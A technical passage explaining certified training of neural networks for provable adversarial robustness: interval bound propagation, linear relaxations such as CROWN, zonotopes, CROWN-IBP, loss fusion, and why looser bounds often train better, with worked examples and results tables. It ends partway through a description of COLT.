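An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on a small convolutional network for 200 steps with ten restarts and found no perturbation within 0.1 that changed how the network classified a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found one that made the network classify it as a two. Certified training avoids this problem by minimising the bound loss, which is cross-entropy computed from proven lower bounds on the margins.

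Training on this loss needs no attack. The bounds are computed with additions, multiplications and maxima, so deep-learning software can differentiate them like any other part of the network. The rival classes with the lowest bounds contribute most to the gradient. With margin bounds of −1.5 and 2, for example, the two terms in the formula are 4.48 and 0.14, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the first class.

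Certified-training methods differ mainly in how they compute the margin bounds.

### Interval bounds

IBP stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron. Gowal and colleagues switch between this form and an equivalent one that stores the interval's centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2.

- An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine. The rule is μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed.
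- ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the rule is l′ = ReLU(l) and u′ = ReLU(u).

The centre-and-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, compared with four for the other form. Bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

In the example network, the input x has centre 0 and radius 1. One ReLU receives x + 1, which has centre 1 and radius 1 and so lies in [0, 2]. The other receives x, which lies in [−1, 1]. By the ReLU rule, their outputs h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1] respectively. The margin is 1.5 + h₁ − 3h₂, so its centre is 1.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1 and its radius is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The lower bound is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is the margin at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1.

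The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are both exact, but combining them introduces error. The pairs (h₁, h₂) that can occur form a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1). The two intervals describe the whole rectangle around that line, and the bound of −1.5 comes from the corner (0, 1), which no input can reach. In a deep network, this kind of error can occur at every layer.

Gowal and colleagues remove one source of looseness in the bounds by merging the subtraction of class scores into the last affine layer, so that the network outputs margins directly. Bounding each score separately and then subtracting the bounds would ignore any dependence between the scores. Suppose the correct class in the example had score 1.5 + 2h₁ − 3h₂ and its rival had score h₁. The margin would be the same as before, but subtracting separate bounds would give a lower bound of −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 instead of −1.5.

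### Linear relaxation of ReLU

A bound can keep more of the connection between neurons if it is a function of the input and not a single number. Affine layers are already linear, and so is any ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout S(x, ε). That leaves the unstable neurons. If such a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

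The upper line joins the values of ReLU at the two ends of the range. In the example network, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Because the margin contains −3·ReLU(x), the upper line gives a lower bound:

margin ≥ 1.5 + (x + 1) − 3(x + 1)/2 = 1 − x/2

At x = 1 the relaxed margin is 0.5, the true minimum, so the relaxation proves robustness where intervals could not. The two terms containing x partly cancel, which is impossible once IBP replaces each with a range of numbers. The result is exact because the worst case is at one end of the range, where the line touches the ReLU. At x = 0, the relaxed margin is 1, while the true margin is 2.5.

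The lower line matters when a ReLU has a positive effect on the margin. For example, a different network with margin 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x) has a true minimum of 0.5, at x = 0. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.5, but α = 0.5 gives the true minimum. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, which is 0.5 here. CROWN, a later method, keeps the error of the relaxation small by setting α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. CROWN usually gives the tighter bound, but in this example it sets α to 0 and gets −0.5.

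Linear relaxation isn't always tighter than intervals. For ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, Wong and Kolter's lower line gives a lower bound of −0.5, whereas the interval lower bound is 0. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that both kinds of linear bound it tested certified fewer images than intervals did on networks trained with IBP.

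### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Wong and Kolter apply the relaxation to every unstable neuron. Each of these neurons' outputs must be at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the upper line. Finding the smallest margin under these constraints is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and constraints are all linear. Standard solvers can handle it, but training would require solving a separate programme for every image and rival class, each with a variable for every neuron.

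They avoid solving it by using the dual. Every linear programme that minimises something has a dual problem that maximises something else, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a number no higher than the original minimum. A quick, imperfect dual solution is therefore still a valid bound. Wong and Kolter found that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution:

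1. Start with the margin's coefficients on the last hidden layer.
2. Keep the coefficient of a ReLU that is always on, and set the coefficient of one that is always off to zero. For an unstable ReLU, multiply it by u/(u − l). If the coefficient is negative, also add the constant part of the upper line.
3. Multiply by the weights of the layer below, add its biases to the constant, and repeat until the input.
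4. Evaluate the resulting linear function at x and subtract ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

In the example network, the starting coefficients are 1 for h₁ and −3 for h₂. The ReLU for h₁ is always on, so its coefficient remains 1. The ReLU for h₂ is unstable, so its coefficient becomes −1.5 and the constant decreases by 1.5. The coefficient of x is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the constant is 1.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1. Step 4 gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as before.

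Step 2 requires l and u for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute them one layer at a time, treating each neuron as an output and bounding it in the same way. They say this part of the method scales worst, because it needs a pass for every input coordinate and another for every unstable neuron. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input coordinates alone require 3,072 passes.

The method gives training a usable objective. On a two-dimensional toy problem, it produced a network that was provably correct everywhere within a radius of 0.08 of each training point. A network trained the ordinary way assigned more than one class within some of those regions.

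### Zonotopes and DiffAI

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) presents DiffAI, which applies a program analysis technique called abstract interpretation to neural network training. The technique replaces the exact set of values a program can produce with a simpler set that contains it. Each operation needs an abstract transformer, a rule that takes a set containing all the operation's possible inputs and returns a set containing all its possible outputs. Applying the layers' transformers in sequence bounds the network's outputs. The paper offers several transformers that trade off speed and precision differently.

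When the simple sets are boxes, this is the same as IBP. Zonotopes are more precise. A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Neurons share these variables, so a zonotope can represent two neurons that rise and fall together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that an affine layer maps one zonotope to another, and only an unstable ReLU requires an approximation. The usual approximation adds a new variable for each such neuron.

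In the example, x = e₁ and h₁ = 1 + e₁. The output of the unstable ReLU lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so a zonotope can represent it as

h₂ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

The margin is then 1.75 − 0.5e₁ − 0.75e₂. Its lowest value is 1.75 − 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.5, which again matches the true minimum. This zonotope includes impossible values, such as an h₂ as low as −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

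Zonotopes require more computation than boxes because of their extra variables. A follow-up, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), uses hybrid zonotopes, which combine shared variables with a separate interval for each neuron. It also adds "abstract layers", which leave the network's ordinary output unchanged but help it train for provable robustness.

### IBP training and its schedules

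DiffAI had already trained networks on boxes. Gowal and colleagues made this work much better by merging the last layer as described above, changing the loss and introducing the changes gradually. They minimise

κ · L(clean margins) + (1 − κ) · L(margin bounds)

The first term is the natural loss, and κ sets its weight. With κ = 0.5, the example network's loss is 0.5 × 0.079 + 0.5 × 1.701 = 0.890. With κ = 0.9, it is 0.241, which is lower than the worst-case loss of 0.474. The weighted sum is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss only when κ is zero. This doesn't affect the certificates, which depend only on the margin bounds.

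During training, κ falls from 1 to a final value, which is 0.5 in most of the experiments. The perturbation radius rises from 0 to its target in a phase called ramp-up. At radius 0, the bounds equal the clean margins, so both terms of the loss are the same and training is ordinary.

The example network shows why it helps to start training with a small radius. For a radius ε of up to 1, its true minimum margin is 2.5 − 2ε, but the interval bound is 2.5 − 4ε. At a radius of 0.1 they are 2.3 and 2.1, close enough for the bound to be useful, but at a radius of 1 they are 0.5 and −1.5. Gowal and colleagues also found that networks can generalise better when the final training radius is larger than the test radius. Their CIFAR-10 networks were trained at a radius 10% larger, according to Zhang and colleagues.

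Interval bounds are loose for most networks, and Gowal and colleagues attribute IBP's success to training that changes the network until the bounds are tight. Suppose training changes only the two output weights of the example network, 1 for h₁ and −3 for h₂. The interval bound combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, so training on it leaves the weight of h₁ unchanged and moves the weight of h₂ towards zero. Once that weight reaches −1.4, the interval bound is 0.1 and IBP can certify the network. At the true worst case, x = 1, h₁ is 2, so increasing its weight would also have raised the margin there. IBP training does not increase it because the interval bound uses a combination of values that no input produces.

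Zhang and colleagues tested how κ affects the result by training CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with their own method, CROWN-IBP. Without any natural loss (κ = 0), natural accuracy was 45.98% and certified accuracy was 33.06%. When κ fell from 1 to 0.5 during training, natural accuracy was 8.6 points higher, at 54.53%, and certified accuracy was 2.6 points lower, at 30.45%.

The best CIFAR-10 result that Gowal and colleagues reported at this radius required a PGD loss in addition to the loss above, as Zhang and colleagues noted after contacting them. IBP certified 31.56% of the test images with the PGD loss and 26.48% without it.

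### CROWN-IBP

Interval bounds are at their loosest early in training, when the network has not yet adapted to them, and this can make training unstable. CROWN-IBP uses a linear relaxation to help with this phase, but without the cost of relaxing everything. It bounds the network in two passes:

1. A forward pass with IBP gives l and u for every hidden neuron.
2. A backward pass with CROWN starts from the margins, replaces each unstable ReLU with the appropriate straight line, and ends with a linear function of the input. The minimum of this function over S(x, ε) is the margin bound.

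Full CROWN also computes the hidden neurons' bounds with backward passes, so its computation grows with the square of the number of layers. CROWN-IBP uses backward passes only for the margins, which are far fewer than the hidden neurons. Starting from the small last layer also lets the software use fast convolution routines. In the example network, IBP gives exact ranges for the hidden neurons, so CROWN-IBP computes the true margin of 0.5.

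Training doesn't keep using this bound to the end. Zhang and colleagues put a mixture of the two bounds into the loss:

margin bound = (1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound

Both are valid lower bounds, so their weighted average is too. β usually falls from 1 to 0 during ramp-up, and training then continues with plain IBP. For the example network, β = 1 gives a margin bound of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, β = 0.5 gives −0.5 and 0.974, and β = 0 gives −1.5 and 1.701.

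Replacing a tight bound with a loose one can help, because tighter bounds often produce worse networks. Zhang and colleagues suspected that linear relaxation restricts the weights too much at large radii. On MNIST, they found that as the radius increased, the weights of a layer trained with a bound like Wong and Kolter's stopped growing and then shrank slightly, while those trained with CROWN-IBP kept growing. For CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255, they kept β at 1 throughout training.

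The early phase with linear bounds made training more reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained small and medium-sized networks with ramp-ups of different lengths. IBP without a natural loss failed to converge stably on some networks when the ramp-up was short. CROWN-IBP had lower certified error at every length they tried.

### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP's backward pass has to bound every margin, so its computation grows with the number of classes. This is manageable for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but the larger image dataset Tiny ImageNet has 200. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this dependence by bounding the loss directly.

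Cross-entropy is log S, where S = 1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …, so an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss. The curve e^(−m) bends upwards, which means that a straight line joining two of its points lies above it between them. Interval bounds give a range for each margin, and the line across that range can replace the exponential. The sum of these lines is a single linear function of the margins, and one backward pass is enough to bound it. (The theorem in the paper refers to this as a lower bound on S, but its inequality requires an upper bound.)

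Loss fusion can also tighten the bound loss. Suppose there are three classes, and the two margins are m₁ = 1 + x and m₂ = 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so the usual bound loss is log(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.099. But the two margins can't both be 0 at once, because they always add up to 2. Each lies between 0 and 2, where e^(−m) is at most 1 − 0.432m. Adding the two lines gives

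S ≤ 1 + 2 − 0.432 · (m₁ + m₂) = 2.135

The bound loss is now log 2.135 = 0.759, which here is the exact worst-case loss. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the usual one if both start from the same margin ranges.

They also automated the derivation of linear bounds, much as deep-learning software automates gradients. Earlier implementations worked only for particular architectures, and each new architecture needed a manual derivation. The automatic version made it possible to train DenseNets, ResNeXts and transformers on linear bounds. It also handles other perturbations, such as replacing up to six words in a sentence with synonyms.

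### Initialisation, batch normalisation and regularisation

Certified training needed a long ramp-up to stay stable, and published CIFAR-10 runs used up to 3,200 epochs. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) linked the need for a long ramp-up to two problems in IBP training.

The bounds explode before training has even begun. In a network with random weights, the average width of the intervals changes from one layer to the next by a factor of

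(n/2) · (average absolute weight)

n is the number of inputs to each neuron. Standard initialisations use weights of around 1/√n, because positive and negative contributions to a neuron's value partly cancel. Interval widths depend on |W|, so nothing cancels and they grow much faster. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, the factor is √n/4, which is 45.25 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

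IBP training also produces too many dead neurons. A ReLU that is off for every allowed perturbation outputs zero, so its interval has zero width and doesn't loosen the bound. Training therefore tends to switch neurons off. If the bias of h₂ in the example network fell from 0 to −1, h₂ would always be zero and the interval bound would rise from −1.5 to 1.5. But h₂ would then contribute nothing to the classifier, and no gradient would flow through it to turn it back on. A network with many dead neurons has less capacity to learn.

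Shi and colleagues use batch normalisation to reduce this imbalance. It rescales each neuron's input to a steady mean and variance across a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Earlier certified networks used it on some layers or none. Shi and colleagues add it after every convolutional and hidden fully connected layer, and calculate the mean and variance from unperturbed images. Normalising the inputs moves the intervals' centres towards zero before the learned shift, so fewer neurons end up permanently off. It also stabilises the variation between the bounds.

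While the perturbation radius ε ramps up to ε_target, the training loss is the bound loss plus two penalties. The first, a tightness penalty, applies when a layer's average interval width is too large relative to the width at the input. The second compares the contributions of always-on and always-off neurons to the mean and variance of the interval centres in each layer, and applies when either group dominates. A tolerance τ sets how much growth or imbalance is allowed. Both penalties have weight λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target), which falls to zero as ε reaches its target, and training then continues on the bound loss alone.

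Shi and colleagues tested these changes separately on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network now standard for comparing certified-training methods. The table gives accuracies averaged over five runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 passes over the data.

| Changes to IBP training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation on convolutional layers only | 42.79% | 30.79% |
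| Batch normalisation on every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| Full batch normalisation and both penalties | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| All changes | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Adding batch normalisation to the one hidden fully connected layer gave the biggest gain, raising certified accuracy by 2.2 points. The new initialisation lowered it by 0.6 points without the penalties but raised it by 0.8 points with them. Shi and colleagues think the initialisation may hurt early training by making the network's outputs vary less. They found it more useful in deeper networks, where the bounds explode more. The penalties depend on batch normalisation, because without it training could satisfy the tightness penalty by shrinking every value in the network.

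These changes are now standard. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, every certified-training method uses the initialisation, the penalties and full batch normalisation, and the CROWN-IBP baseline also uses loss fusion. They also found errors in how existing code handled batch normalisation. Some programs calculated the natural loss with the current batch's mean and variance but the robust loss with running averages from earlier batches. The two losses were therefore computed for slightly different networks and could not be combined for training. Other programs split a batch into smaller pieces to save memory and normalised each piece separately. Mao and colleagues fixed both problems by calculating the mean and variance once for the full batch and using them for every part of the loss.

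## Why looser bounds often train better networks

Networks trained with IBP, the loosest bound in common use, often have higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter bounds, even though a tighter bound gives a loss closer to the worst-case loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five bounds. They measured tightness by certifying an ordinary MNIST network at 100 radii and taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained new networks with each bound.

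| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox is a hybrid zonotope that treats affine layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs.

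Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the bound used to train it, which could have distorted the comparison. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used one complete verifier for every network, and IBP still beat CROWN on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, by 77.23% to 66.69%.

However, IBP's advantage depends on the radius. The next table shows certified accuracies for a shallow CIFAR-10 network, converted from the verified errors that Lee et al. report in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*.

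| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP, without the switch | Wong and Kolter's | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% | 33.10% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

At 2/255, Wong and Kolter's bound beats IBP by almost seven points. By 8/255 it is two points behind.

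### The argument that tightness should help

The case for tight bounds has three premises:

1. On any given network, a tighter bound certifies every image that a looser bound certifies.
2. The best weights for the tighter bound therefore certify at least as many images as the best weights for the looser one.
3. Training on a bound finds weights that are close to the best for that bound.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1. With the weights that are best for the looser bound, the tighter bound certifies at least as many images, and it might certify more with other weights. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem.

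Premise 1 holds only when one bound is strictly tighter than the other, which is true of few pairs. Linear bounds, for instance, are looser than intervals on some networks. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, yet training with it gave worse results, with 57.0% against 74.0% for IBP on a fully connected MNIST network. Since the first two premises are true for this pair, premise 3 must be false.

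Tighter bounds could produce worse networks because gradient descent gets stuck before reaching the best weights, or because the networks reach a low training loss but do poorly on test images. The learning curves of Lee and colleagues favour the first explanation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 8/255. At the start, the training loss was 1.64 with IBP, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP and 0.85 with Wong and Kolter's bound. By the end, IBP had the lowest loss, although its bound is the loosest. If poor generalisation were the only problem, the tighter bounds should have kept their lower training loss.

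### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues propose two properties that make a bound hard to optimise. A bound is discontinuous if an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make it jump. CROWN has this problem because it switches the lower line of an unstable ReLU from slope 0 to slope 1 when u becomes larger than |l|. Their example is a single neuron with output

ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1

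For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN's bound is also 1 when w is zero or negative. Once w is above zero, the slope switches and the bound becomes w, so it drops from 1 to 0 and then climbs back to 1 as w increases. At w = 0.1, the gradient shows that increasing w would raise the bound, but not that the bound is already 1 just to the left of zero.

hBox jumps when an unstable ReLU becomes always on, because it then replaces an interval with an exact relation. IBP and Wong and Kolter's bound are always continuous. In the latter, the slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l approaches zero and approaches 0 as u does, so it meets the exact values for stable neurons without a gap.

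Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Shift the first layer's weights by δ in the gradient direction, and each bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest degree that can occur. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so their bounds are made of straight pieces. For CROWN and Wong and Kolter's bound, it can be as high as

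2 · 3^B · M^(B+1)

M is the number of neurons per layer, and B is the number of affine layers minus two. The slope u/(u − l) is already a ratio of functions of δ, and every further layer combines M such ratios. With three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the degree can reach 60,000. The actual curve may be much simpler than this worst case, but high-degree curves can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

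Only IBP, the loosest of the five bounds, has neither of these problems. hBox is discontinuous, Wong and Kolter's bound is highly sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP are both. This fits the results, but the bounds differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each property matters.

A more controlled experiment trained networks with deliberately loosened versions of IBP. One version widened the interval entering every ReLU by a constant ω at both ends. The others widened it by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped as the bounds changed, and they differed in how often it jumped. At ω = 2, the constant version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. The version with the fewest jumps certified 78.3% because its bounds were tighter. Certified accuracy fell to 68.0% with 100 times as many jumps, and to 11.3%, no better than guessing, with 1,000 times as many. A few discontinuities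 therefore do little harm, but enough of them can ruin training even when the bounds are about equally tight.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the existing bounds. Keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 for unstable neurons removes the switch but creates a new jump where a neuron turns permanently off. Removing that jump as well makes the bound much looser. Both versions did worse than CROWN, and none of the modifications they tried beat IBP.

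### Smoothness of the loss

Lee and colleagues studied the same difficulty by measuring how much the loss varied along the gradient direction during training and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. IBP's loss varied little throughout. Gradients were unstable early in ramp-up for Wong and Kolter's method and in the middle of ramp-up for CROWN-IBP.

They trace this to the coefficients of the input in the final linear bound, which they call g. For the example network, linear relaxation gives the margin bound 1 − x/2, so g is −0.5. IBP gives the constant −1.5, so g is zero. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights before and after an update, the change in the loss gradient is at most the average over the training images of

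max over rival classes of [ 2ε‖∇g‖ + R‖∇g(θ₂) − ∇g(θ₁)‖ + C‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ]

The gradients of g are with respect to the weights, R limits the size of the inputs, and C depends on the smoothness of the rest of the bound. For IBP the first two terms vanish. The first term also grows with ε, which is consistent with tight bounds losing their advantage at larger radii. The expression is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a linear bound must have a rough loss.

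Their own method modifies CROWN-IBP. It starts from random lower slopes and takes one gradient step to tighten the bound, which tends to push many slopes to zero and so makes g smoother. It has the highest certified accuracy in the table above at every radius except 2/255. Setting all the lower slopes of unstable neurons to zero also made the loss smooth, but gave looser bounds and worse results, so smoothness alone isn't enough.

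CROWN-IBP usually switches to interval bounds during training. Zhang and colleagues thought this works because the tight bound provides a good starting point for IBP, while Lee and colleagues argue that gradually adding IBP makes the loss smoother. At 8/255, the switch raises certified accuracy from 26.66% to 33.06%, but at 2/255 it lowers it from 53.78% to 47.74%. The figures with the switch come from the original CROWN-IBP work, so differences in training may account for part of the change.

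### Smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise

If rough loss surfaces are what hold tight bounds back, smoothing the surface should let them win. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at the weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Averaging the loss over random noise provably makes it continuous and differentiable any number of times, if the original loss doesn't grow too fast. The noise level σ has to be right. On a small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

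Computing the exact average takes too much computation, so two methods estimate its gradient instead. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at weights θ + e and θ − e for many random vectors e, then adds up these vectors, each multiplied by the difference between its two losses. It doesn't need the gradient of the bound. RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. RGS is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but where the loss jumps, it doesn't in general give the gradient of the smoothed loss.

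The table shows certified accuracy for a three-layer network with 5,200 weights on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10. The tight bound, which Balauca and colleagues call DeepPoly, is mathematically identical to CROWN.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
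| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row. At the two small radii, it also beats ordinary IBP training, as expected if optimisation were the obstacle. At the two large radii, ordinary IBP training remains the best. The comparison within PGPE may be unfair to IBP because PGPE training started from PGD-trained networks, on which interval bounds are very loose. IBP did three to four points worse with PGPE than with ordinary training.

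RGS allowed Balauca and colleagues to train larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 weights reached a certified accuracy of 54.91% with CROWN and RGS, compared with 45.36% for IBP. CROWN with ordinary gradients already reached 53.16%, so smoothing accounts for only 1.75 points of the gain. A wider version with 1.25 million weights reached 59.34%, more than the 55.99% that IBP achieves on CNN7, which has 17.2 million weights. This is below the 63.24% that Balauca and colleagues list for a hybrid method on CNN7.

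At 8/255, the five-layer network reached only 25.25% certified accuracy with CROWN and RGS, against 29.12% with IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised the CROWN and RGS result to 29.25%, barely above IBP alone. Smoothing therefore makes tight bounds more competitive but doesn't remove the paradox at large radii. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii create many more unstable neurons, so that a network can't be certified without the stronger regularisation of IBP.

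IBP trains the five-layer CIFAR-10 network in one hour on a single L4 GPU. CROWN with RGS takes about 350 GPU-hours, or 2.2 for each of the 160 passes over the data, and PGPE would take an estimated 48 GPU-hours per pass. RGS only doubles the training time, so most of the increase over IBP comes from CROWN itself, which required too much compute to use on CNN7.

### Propagation tightness and its price

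Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, introduce propagation tightness to measure how well intervals describe a network:

τ = radius of the smallest interval that contains all possible outputs / radius of the IBP interval

If τ is 1, IBP is exact. In the example network, the margin's true range is 0.5 to 2.5, a radius of 1. IBP gives a range of −1.5 to 3.5, a radius of 2.5, so τ is 0.4. The exact range is too hard to compute for large networks, so Mao and colleagues compare how fast the two radii grow under a perturbation too small to switch any ReLU on or off. On a small MNIST network, the average error of this approximation was at most 0.5% for perturbation radii up to 0.05, the radius used in training, and 2.2% at 0.1.

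The ratio τ falls below 1 when contributions cancel. Suppose an input reaches an output along two paths, one multiplying it by 3 and the other by −2. The output changes by 1 for each unit of input, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 5, so τ is 0.2. A single path with weight 1 computes the same function and has τ = 1. IBP training penalises the width of the interval, so it favours weights whose contributions don't cancel. For networks without ReLUs, and under several assumptions about the gradients, Mao and colleagues prove that reducing the extra loss caused by the perturbation doesn't lower τ.

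Avoiding cancellation restricts what the network can compute. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if all paths between any given input and output have the same sign. With d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall input-output matrix can be chosen freely (19 of 100 when d = 10). Ordinary image classifiers rely heavily on cancellation, for example when a filter detects an edge by subtracting one side from the other.

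Mao and colleagues measured τ for five training methods on the same four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty, and SABR computes them for a small part of the allowed region. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Method | Radius | Tightness τ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
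| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, natural accuracy falls as τ rises. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a τ of only 0.033, so a strong verifier can certify a network even when its interval bounds are about thirty times too wide. At 8/255, the two methods with τ above 0.9 have the highest certified accuracy. IBP's heavy regularisation therefore mostly hurts at small radii, but at large radii the benefit of making proofs possible can outweigh the harm.

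Tightness also explains why certified training works better with wide networks than with deep ones. In a network with random weights, τ shrinks with the square root of the width but exponentially with depth, so a deep network needs more regularisation to compensate. When Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Widening CNN7 kept increasing that share, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

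### Proven limits of interval analysis

Mao and colleagues summarise two theoretical results that seem to conflict on whether the limits of IBP come from intervals themselves or from training. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that IBP cannot be precise for functions with points of non-invertibility, meaning points around which different inputs give the same output. The example network has such a point at x = 0, where its margin stops rising and starts to fall.

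The results are compatible because an error can be made arbitrarily small without reaching zero. A certificate only requires the lower bound on every margin to be positive, so the impossibility of exact bounds doesn't by itself prevent high certified accuracy.

The approximation theorem also has limited practical use. It shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a limited set of images will find one of reasonable size. Mao and colleagues also cite a proof that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough, but a global optimum of the training loss doesn't guarantee good performance on test images.

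Measurements on trained networks suggest that imprecise bounds are not what directly limits certified accuracy. For the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in CTBENCH, certified accuracy was only 0.2 points below adversarial accuracy, so a perfect verifier could have added at most 0.2 points. Most of the loss from IBP training at this radius comes from images that the network misclassifies, either unperturbed or under attack.

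## Hybrid training by bounding part of the input region or the network

IBP training makes networks easy to certify but much less accurate, while tighter bounds are hard to optimise. SABR and TAPS keep interval bounds but use them less. SABR computes them for only a small part of the allowed input region, and TAPS computes them for only the first layers of the network. Both use an attack for the rest. COLT, an older method, attacks hidden activations inside a zonotope.

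### COLT

Balunović and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced convex layerwise adversarial training, or COLT. It trains a network in stages:

1. Train the whole network with PGD attacks on the images.
2. Freeze the weights of the first layer. For each image, pass S(x, ε) through this layer as a zonotope, which gives a region that contains every possible set of hidden values.
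3. Run PGD inside that region to find hidden values with a high loss.
4. Update the remaining layers to lower the loss at those values.
5. Freeze the next layer and repeat steps 2 to 4, moving the attack one layer deeper each time.

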